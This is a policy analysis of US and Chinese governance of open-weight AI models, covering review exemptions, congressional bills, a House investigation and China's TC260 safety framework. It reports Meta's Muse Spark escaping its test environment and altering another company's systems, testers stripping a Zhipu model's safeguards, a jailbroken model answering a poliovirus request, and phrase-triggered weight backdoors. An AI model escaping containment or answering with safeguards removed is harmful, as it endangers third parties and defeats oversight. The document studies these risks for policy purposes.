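| Closed US model with state-of-the-art cyber ability | Developer voluntarily submits it before release |
| Other closed US model | Not covered |
| US open-weight model | Exempt, possibly until a breakthrough in capability |
| Chinese open-weight model | Not covered, though CAISI tests some after release |

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and described those models' safeguards as consistently weak. Chinese open models therefore get some official scrutiny after release, while the framework contains no requests or requirements for American open models at any stage.

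Although the review is voluntary, the exemption still benefits developers. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems came to light later. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company could also reasonably fear an export order if it refused to cooperate.

Official support for open models was less consistent than the Action Plan implied. In August 2026 the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that open-weight AI was missing.

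### Competition and small firms

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the exemption followed a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. The campaigners defended open models in general, arguing that these models let entrepreneurs adapt AI cheaply and keep a few large companies from controlling the market. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea. But he thinks the campaign went too far, because developers can be free to publish their models and still have to undergo a safety review first.

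The argument about small firms is stronger against a ban than against a review. Most small firms use open models and do not train leading ones. If a start-up trained a modest model, the model would fall below the cyber threshold even without an exemption. Review would harm small firms only if it delayed a leading open model by a few weeks or led its developer not to release it. A high threshold would protect small firms nearly as well as exempting every open model.

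Competition with China is a better reason. If Moonshot can publish as soon as a model is ready while an American rival waits 30 days for the government, the American company loses part of its advantage in a market where the leading models change every few months. American businesses have shown they will use whichever open model is cheap and good. In September 2026 a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

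Success in this competition would, however, increase CBRN risk. An American open model that only matched the best Chinese one would add little risk, but one that clearly beat it would raise the level of help available to everyone. The policy is meant to produce this stronger kind of model, for which a review before publication would be most useful.

### Whether the same hazards call for the same review

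Critics of the exemption argue that a model's dangers do not depend on how its developer releases it. MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the system, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because it will be open. The example shows that the exemption is inconsistent in principle, but the exemption may make no difference to Meta in practice, because the framework might not cover the company's closed models either.

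Supporters can answer that open models usually reach a given ability later than closed ones. This argument is serious for cybersecurity. The June order is meant to give defenders a head start. If they get one when a closed model first reaches a new level of hacking ability, they can fix many vulnerabilities before an open model catches up.

The same reasoning works less well for biological weapons. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days, while vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA screening take much longer to improve. If the best open models are only about three months behind closed ones, as Raschka estimated, finding a dangerous ability in a closed model leaves little time to prepare. The framework would not reliably provide that warning, because its reported trigger measures only cyber ability.

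Some people also argue that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards after release. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to exempt closed models from testing. This understates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and block them. A stronger reply is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. If the model then gives a novice a lot of help, the developer and the government find out while they can still act. The weakness of the safeguards matters much less if the model gives no useful help without them.

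MacCarthy also describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered. The demonstration shows that a modified model may answer a plainly malicious request, but not that the answer was correct or that a novice could have followed it.

To reduce risk, a review must also have consequences. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail and argues that it could enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. He would apply the same conditions to foreign models sold in the US, partly to give the US more leverage in safety talks with China.

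### The House investigation of Chinese models

Congress has paid more attention to Chinese open models than to American ones. In April 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation. The announcement, House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), warned that models copied from American ones might lack the guardrails that stop people from getting help with chemical or biological agents.

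The committees' Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry examined the origins and training of Chinese models, and whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings.

1. American companies use Chinese open models widely, but much of this use is hard to trace.
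2. Low cost, easy customisation and strong performance explain their popularity, and the United States has no competitive open alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms supply some of the training data.
4. Beijing uses open release deliberately to make other countries dependent, and its companies have begun to charge for what they first gave away.
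5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of their security flaws.

The report's case studies show how US companies depend on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take up to six months. It could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, so its dependence was limited.

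The report's evidence of danger is mainly about hacking. An American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It was comparable in ability to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 weakening the Zhipu model's safeguards, which cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The foreword also describes break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

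The low cost of removing safeguards could also matter for weapons, but none of the five findings or five groups of recommendations is about CBRN risk. The public case is mainly about dependence, copying and cyber risk, despite the warning in the April announcement. There is also a classified annex, which may deal with other threats.

The 12 recommendations follow from these priorities. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product. The chairmen also want systematic testing of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contracts and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

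These measures could reduce dependence and help companies learn what software they run. Most would do little to stop a novice seeking a weapon, who can download the model at home without a federal contract. The exception is systematic testing, which could cover CBRN abilities if the government chose to measure them. The initiative to build American open models would raise the question of whether anyone should test those models for weapons risk before publication, which the August framework doesn't address.

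### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Whether each applies to open-weight models would depend on its definition of covered models, and a definition like the one in the August framework would exclude them. If open models are included, the three proposals would affect them differently.

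| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely effect on open weights, if covered |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have to find the danger and block the model before publication |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The developer could not publish until the regulator had decided |
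| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions | Evaluators could test the weights early, but liability might not cover deliberate misuse |

The MONITOR Act suits open weights best as a safety measure because it requires a check before release. It would also impose the greatest burden on developers and depart furthest from the Action Plan's principle that developers should decide how to release their models. The FRONTIER Act's power to block models could provide the same protection, but only if officials used it before release. Without binding standards, developers would know less about which results might lead to a block.

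The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators access to a model before anyone outside the developer had it. Its liability rule, as Transformer describes it, covers harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions, such as breaking into another company's systems. The developer might not be liable if someone deliberately used a downloaded model to make a toxin. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could slow both open and closed models. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about six times as long as closed models' estimated lead over open ones.

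## The Chinese economic and strategic case for open source

The Chinese government has promoted open source in AI since 2017. Its planning documents treat shared models, tools and code as a way to spread AI through the economy, cope with US controls on advanced chips and win partners abroad. Chinese companies have their own motives for publishing weights, and some keep their best models closed.

### What the documents commit the state to do

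The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 encouraged open source with the aim, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, of combining the strengths of universities, companies and government with public data and infrastructure. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase "open source and openness", which China's leader Xi Jinping still uses, back to this plan. Its drafters were thinking of shared software and research, since the Google paper behind today's language models had come out only days earlier. The phrase is therefore not evidence that China decided in 2017 to give away its most capable models.

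Open source has been a theme of Chinese diplomacy since at least October 2023, when the Foreign Ministry promoted it in a Global AI Governance Initiative, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a non-binding action plan for all countries. The official text, the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". The version in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared basic resources and lower barriers to using AI, partly so that countries do not pay for the same work twice. A month later, according to CCTV+'s *China-AI/Global Cooperation* (2025), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, promised to share technical solutions with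 other countries.

The most specific instructions came in August 2025, when the State Council, China's cabinet, sent *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) to every ministry and provincial government. The document, usually called the AI Plus opinions, tells them to support open-source communities, pool models, tools and datasets openly, and create ways to evaluate and reward contributions. It also says universities should count open-source work towards students' course credits and the recognition of teaching staff. Abroad, it wants officials to push for AI technology to be "open-source and accessible" and to help developing countries build their capabilities. The passages on open source contain no budget or deadline.

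The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, gives open source less space. In EUCLERA's English translation, the government commits to strengthening the open-source ecosystem at home and speeding up the development of open-source systems and communities worldwide. Each commitment is one sentence in a very long document. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's overall tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers were doing.

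Xi gave the policy its most prominent endorsement at the next Shanghai conference, on 17 July 2026. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the address his most detailed discussion of AI so far. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then stressed risk and control. He made no firm promises about open source, but he did promise that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system.

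The NDRC and other departments released an action plan the same day. Its eight initiatives include sharing open-source ecosystems and widening access to computing power, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan also encourages countries to build international open-source communities together.

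Together, these documents commit officials to supporting a culture and infrastructure of sharing. The passages on open source neither require any company to publish weights nor promise that China's strongest models will stay open. The government could meet nearly all of these commitments even if the only open models were a generation old.

### Spreading AI through industry

The AI Plus opinions call for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though they do not define the rate. Free weights help because they remove one of the costs of trying AI. A software supplier to a factory can download a model, fine-tune it on the factory's fault records and run it on local machines. The supplier pays for computing and staff, but not for the model.

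Low prices help firms that prefer to use a developer's service. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, compares two models with equal scores on an index of general ability. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Beijing lowers costs further by subsidising access to models, and the governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half.

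Luong argues that adoption then leads to more adoption. Factories, warehouses and robots that run cheap models produce data about the physical world, developers use the data to improve their models, and better models attract more users. China lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it. American chip controls have little effect on this process, because it depends much more on how many places use AI than on who can train the largest model.

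The argument is weakest on how data gets back to the developer. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers sends nothing back, so the developer loses information it would get from a closed service unless it arranges for customers to share it. At least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, and state media described arrangements for passing feedback to DeepSeek. Such arrangements need a working relationship with the customer, and they could work equally well with a closed model.

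### Adoption abroad

Chinese open models have spread quickly. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face in September 2025. In the same month, 63 per cent of all new derivatives on the site (models that someone has fine-tuned or otherwise altered and then published) were built on Chinese originals, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, and Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) put the number above 200,000 in August.

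Derivative models are better evidence of use than downloads because making one takes work, and traffic is better evidence still. According to the Takshashila Institution, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, studied 100 trillion tokens and found that the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in late 2025. The share among all AI users is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models.

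### Making up for scarce computing power

Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American competitors, mainly because US export controls keep the best chips from them. Luong's figures for 2025 show the size of the gap.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending, 2025 | At least $350 billion (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google) | Under $40 billion (major cloud companies); another estimate is $98 billion |
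| Forecast for 2026 | Over $400 billion | About the same as 2025 |
| Most training compute known for one model, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) |

American spending was about nine times China's if the lower estimate of Chinese spending is right, and less than four times if the higher one is. The gap in training compute was about 33 to one. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. Their source is a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the figure is less reliable than the spending estimates.

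According to Cheung and Wang, China compensates by letting developers around the world improve its models. This is only partly true, because most outside developers fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. Thousands of derivatives make Qwen more useful to more people, but they do not replace the huge training run needed to produce a stronger Qwen.

Sharing methods saves more computing power, because when a laboratory publishes a technique that works, its competitors don't have to use scarce chips to find it themselves. DeepSeek did this with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model handles each token. One Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Other companies had used the design earlier, but DeepSeek's version worked especially well, and many Chinese developers adopted the approach. DeepSeek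 in turn used Qwen and Llama as the starting point for small versions of its R1 model.

Publishing a model's weights also lets other people's computers handle some of the developer's user requests. Webster points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 chips and needs 6,000 to answer requests, which leaves 4,000 for training. If it publishes the weights and half of the requests move to other companies' computers, it needs only 3,000 chips to answer the rest and can train with 7,000. The start-up loses the revenue from the users who leave, but the loss is smaller if it could not have served them properly anyway.

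### Helping Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia's position rests on software as well as hardware. Most AI developers write for CUDA, its programming platform, and a model that runs well there may run slowly or fail on another company's chip. That company's engineers have to find the operations that cause problems, rewrite them for their own hardware and check that the model still gives the same answers. Published weights let them do this on a real model without needing permission. Cheung and Wang argue that Washington can restrict chips but not the software being developed for Chinese ones.

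Chinese planners want this kind of coordination. The AI Plus opinions call for software that supports domestic chips, and the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for joint innovation across models, chips, cloud services and applications. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and other manufacturers displayed systems labelled as tested or ready for the leading Chinese models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of reports from the event (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

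So far the benefit comes mostly from running models and much less from training them. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best, and that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners outside China. Liang reportedly said that four Huawei chips do the work of one from Nvidia. Zhipu, however, has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips, and Huawei has built a system that links up to 8,192 of its newest chips to make up for their individual weakness.

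### Protection from being cut off

A customer of a closed foreign model sends data abroad, cannot inspect the system and can lose access overnight. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, legal scholars whose work Cheung and Wang summarise, add that a closed Chinese model would keep the data at home and under Chinese oversight, but its provider could still withdraw it. A user who has the weights can keep running the model even if the provider withdraws it. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can also use it offline and fine-tune it on secret data. Gu Lingyun, an academic who spoke at a meeting at China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

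In June 2026, an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Z.ai released a large open model a day after Anthropic cut off access. Any foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 could see the advantage of a model that nobody could switch off.

Having a model's weights gives users less independence if they lack the computers to run it. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and a customer there depends on Huawei much as it would depend on an American provider. The customer has the advantage of being able to move the same model to another host, but only if it can find and afford one.

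### Influence in developing countries

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and no major Western democracy has joined. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the NDRC's plan as a list of tasks for the organization, although the plan does not name it. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China lent money to poorer countries, and argue that access to models now serves the purpose that lending served then.

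The offer appeals to governments that have no leading AI company and cannot afford American prices. It also has takers in rich countries, such as Singapore, whose national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. US House investigators believe Beijing intends to create this dependence.

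Some Chinese scholars openly expect open-weight models to spread Chinese influence. Zhang Huibin, an academic, predicts that countries that receive the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", and calls this using technology to carry rules. The licences give some reason to doubt this prediction. Those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 let anyone use, change and redistribute the models, so a government can retrain one to suit its own laws or replace it when something better appears. Chinese cloud contracts, chips and training courses seem more likely to create lasting ties, because they are harder to replace than a model.

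### Why companies publish their weights

The Chinese state created good conditions for open models but did not plan their success in detail. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund with little or no direct state support, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Public money has mostly gone into education, research and computing infrastructure, though some cities now fund open-source projects directly. At the 2026 conference, lab heads told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their weights, and Graylin's group concluded that commercial reasons mattered more than political ones.

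Lack of trust abroad is one reason Chinese companies release open-weight models. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when the company is Chinese. Open weights let these customers use a model without sending data to China. Companies that plan to expand overseas also often resist selling shares to Chinese governments, because state ownership can deter foreign customers.

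Publicity is another reason to release models openly. Zhipu kept its main model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing the attention DeepSeek's R1 received in January 2025. Li reasoned that a company can become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from a larger market. Fame also helps start-ups attract investors and researchers. Competition led more companies to release open models, including, in June 2025, Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models.

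Chinese companies earn money from free models in several ways. Alibaba hopes that firms using Qwen will rent its cloud computers. DeepSeek has installed models on the premises of public bodies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model by name. Many companies also sell access to their own open models through an API, and foreign customers provide a growing share of that income because Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI services. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so whether it stays open may depend more on the state's wishes than it does for its competitors.

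The same search for revenue leads some companies to keep their best models closed. ByteDance has not released its Doubao models. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen3-Max only through its API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release all the weights and managers who cared more about API income. Schaefer expects this pressure to grow, since each generation costs more to train and a company cannot charge for weights that anyone can copy.

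### Which benefits need the best weights to be public

China could keep some of these benefits even if its developers delayed publishing their most capable models or never published them. The table shows how each benefit would probably fare if developers held back new weights for a few months, or if they kept releasing weaker models but never their strongest ones.

| Benefit | After a delay of a few months | With a closed top tier |
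|---|---|---|
| Adoption in Chinese industry | Almost unchanged | Mostly survives, since cheaper models do most routine work |
| Shared methods and outside improvements | Arrive later | Survive for weaker models; technical papers could still spread some methods |
| Optimisation of Chinese chips | Unchanged if developers share weights privately | Unchanged if developers share weights privately |
| Protection of Chinese state users | Unchanged if they receive private copies | Unchanged if they receive private copies |
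| Protection of foreign users | Existing copies keep working | Lost for tasks that need the strongest model |
| Influence in developing countries | Mostly survives | Survives while the open models beat other free ones |
| Publicity and trust abroad | Weaker if the delay is long | Much weaker |

The arguments closest to national security depend least on public release. Zhipu can give Huawei its weights under a contract, and a ministry can insist on its own copy of an unreleased model. Small chipmakers would be worse off without public release, because they might not get such contracts. But China has few enough advanced AI chipmakers for developers to deal with them one by one.

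Alibaba's experience suggests that a company can keep its best models closed without stopping adoption of its open ones. While Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, Qwen remained the most popular open family, and the counts of its derivatives by Luong and Takshashila Institution doubled within five months. Most people who adapt a model want one that is cheap and good enough, and many could not run the largest model anyway. However, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai kept publishing their best models during this period, and Alibaba may have benefited from the reputation they earned for Chinese open models.

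Short delays in releasing weights already happen for business reasons. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its weights on 27 July. According to The Wire China (2026), the model took first place on a prominent coding leaderboard within a day of the announcement, which meant that much of the publicity came before anyone could download it. Moonshot had promised the weights by a fixed date, and an open-ended wait might have attracted less goodwill.

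A longer delay would weaken China's position in its competition with the United States. Raschka's estimates imply that the best open models are about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If Chinese developers waited that long before each release, their newest public models would be roughly level with Ergo, and they would lose much of their advantage among users who want the strongest model they can download. The effect on developing countries would depend on whether an American company offered something as good for free. According to The Strategist, Sheehan thinks open source brings the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to abandon the policy.

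China could also keep a model's weights public but restrict what the model can do. A model used to plan deliveries, write software or answer citizens' questions does not need the ability to guide a novice through work with a dangerous pathogen, so developers could remove that ability without harming most of the uses described here. The restriction would mainly affect science. The AI Plus opinions call for closer cooperation between AI and biomanufacturing, and engineering microbes to produce medicines requires some of the same knowledge as making a biological weapon.

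## How Chinese safety documents treat open weights and weapons knowledge

Chinese leaders usually pair support for open source with a demand for security. In his July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping made four points on AI, with openness and innovation first and awareness of risk second. Webster traces the pairing to Xi's 2014 declaration that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also commit the state to placing equal emphasis on development and security. In Webster's view, officials recognise that the two aims can conflict but have not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

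The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety. It appears in the name of the committee that wrote China's main AI safety framework, where the official English is "cybersecurity", and in the framework's title, where it is "safety". A promise to keep AI *anquan* could therefore refer to bad medical advice, hacking, politically forbidden text or help with a nerve agent. Whether a document is meant to cover weapons is clear only from the specific risks it lists.

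### A technical framework backed by the internet regulator

The most detailed official account of AI risk comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards. It published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 and has issued a new version each September since. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, backs this work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC released version 2.0 on its website in Chinese and English. The CAC also guided the drafting of version 3.0, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters included research bodies close to the regulator, other institutes and companies.

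The framework is only guidance, according to *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a summary of version 1.0 by the law firm Haynes Boone. It therefore matters mainly as evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treats version 2.0 as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Some of these ideas may later be included in the standards that regulators use to assess companies.

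The opening principles of version 1.0 give equal weight to development and security. One line puts innovation first, and the next makes risk prevention the "starting point and ultimate goal". Version 3.0 keeps both instructions. Neither version states which instruction takes priority when a model is both useful and dangerous.

### What the framework says about weapons

Version 1.0 lists the misuse of dual-use technology among its "real-world risks". The wording closely resembles the definition of a dual-use foundation model in the US executive order of October 2023.

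| Element | US executive order (2023) | Framework 1.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| People of concern | Non-experts | Non-experts |
| Effect of the model | Substantially lowers the barrier of entry | Greatly reduces the capability requirements |
| Actions | Design, synthesise, acquire or use | Design, synthesise, acquire and use |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Nuclear, biological and chemical, plus missiles |
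| Related cyber risk | Automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| Measure of how much help is too much | None | None |
| Practical effect | Helped define which developers had to report to the government | Voluntary countermeasures |

Both texts use the same four verbs in the same order, then describe nearly the same cyber risk. TC260's drafters probably consulted the American text, although the passage does not cite it. They left out radiological weapons and added missiles, which can deliver the other weapons.

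The two governments described the danger in almost the same way, but only the American order used the description to define a class of models. TC260 presented the danger as a possible result of "improper use or abuse" and did not suggest how a developer could tell whether a particular model was dangerous.

Version 2.0 gave more detail on how the danger might arise and, according to China Daily, warned of a loss of control over the "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and passes the relevant parts to the model along with the user's question. TC260 warned that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to acquire know-how, then make and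 use weapons, undermining existing control regimes.

That passage is about people with violent aims, while version 1.0 was about people without expertise. The two groups overlap, but a terrorist organisation might recruit a trained chemist, and most people without training have no wish to hurt anyone. The difference affects how to test a model, because a study of complete beginners would show little about how much time the model saves a chemist.

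Scholars at Tsinghua University discussed the same problem with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich in February 2026. The following month they published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal networks and other non-state actors. One essay is about terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and another is about whether China and the United States can limit the risk together.

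### Which countermeasures survive publication

Version 1.0 contains four technical measures related to weapons. TC260 wrote them for AI systems in general and did not discuss how each would work after a developer published the weights.

| Measure in version 1.0 | Effect on a closed model | Effect on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training | Reduces what the model knows | Same at release, but users can add the data back |
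| Remove features that people might abuse and limit the service to its intended purpose | The provider can enforce this | Users can change the model or its purpose |
| Trace how people use the system, to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction | The provider can examine accounts and logs | The developer cannot see use of downloaded copies |
| Follow export controls when supplying models abroad | Depends on the controls in force | Depends on whether the controls cover publication |

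The data measure is the most useful for open models because the developer can complete it before release. It is also unusually firm, since TC260 wants developers to select training data strictly enough to "ensure exclusion" of sensitive material but only asks them to improve their ability to trace use.

Excluding the data would be difficult. A paper on how a virus enters human cells may help one person design a vaccine and another make the virus more dangerous. If developers removed only explicit weapons instructions, the model would still learn much of the underlying biology, but removing whole fields would make it less useful to medical researchers. Version 1.0 does not specify how much to exclude, and it includes no independent check that a developer has excluded anything.

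Retrieval also weakens this protection. If a developer removes every paper on a certain toxin before training, someone who downloads the model can still give it those papers and ask it to explain them. The model may explain them less well than if it had trained on them, but it can help a reader follow a procedure it hasn't memorised.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, says that version 2.0 of the framework gives specific technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The Carnegie Endowment says it also introduced a scheme for grading risks.

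The main text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) bases these grades on factors such as where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. These factors suit a system that controls a power grid or serves millions of customers better than they suit the weapons risk, which could come from a single copy of a model on one person's computer. The summary does not list open release as a factor, even though open release determines whether anyone can withdraw the model later.

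### How the framework treats open models

The risk list in version 1.0 has no entry for open-weight models. The closest entry concerns developers who build on someone else's foundation model and inherit its security flaws. By September 2025, open models had spread around the world, and the Carnegie Endowment names this as one of the changes that version 2.0 responded to.

In Version 3.0, TC260 writes that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. American officials had made the same two points in 2024. TC260 also criticizes closed models because their providers design the safety rules alone, outsiders have difficulty checking those rules, and users cannot adjust them. It presents both forms of release as having weaknesses that developers need to address, and does not recommend closing models.

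Chinese officials also worry about harm to the people who use open-source software, which is a separate problem from misuse. An attacker could hide a backdoor in a component that thousands of companies install, or alter a model's weights so that it behaves badly when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Testing for backdoors protects users from this kind of sabotage, but a model without backdoors could still help someone make a toxin.

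When version 3.0 came out, a senior technical official acknowledged gaps in testing for both problems. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft the framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. For an open model, regulators would have to do the spot checks before release to prevent misuse.

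### What the binding rules cover

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

It is less clear whether the measures apply to a developer that only publishes weights. If it uploads them to a foreign website and runs no service in China, it can reasonably argue that they do not. The measures do apply to a Chinese company that then builds a public chatbot on those weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish weights and also run services in China, so regulators can regulate these companies through their services.

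Özcan and colleagues found that the measures place less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as testing for abilities that emerge unexpectedly. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. TC260's 2024 standard for these assessments lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for certain uses.

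Under that standard, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those used in the test. The standard mentions biological and chemical weapons in a general instruction to pay attention to long-term risks, but does not list them as a separate item among the 31. A tester might include a weapons question under the ban on promoting terrorism, but the standard contains no test of how much practical help a model gives.

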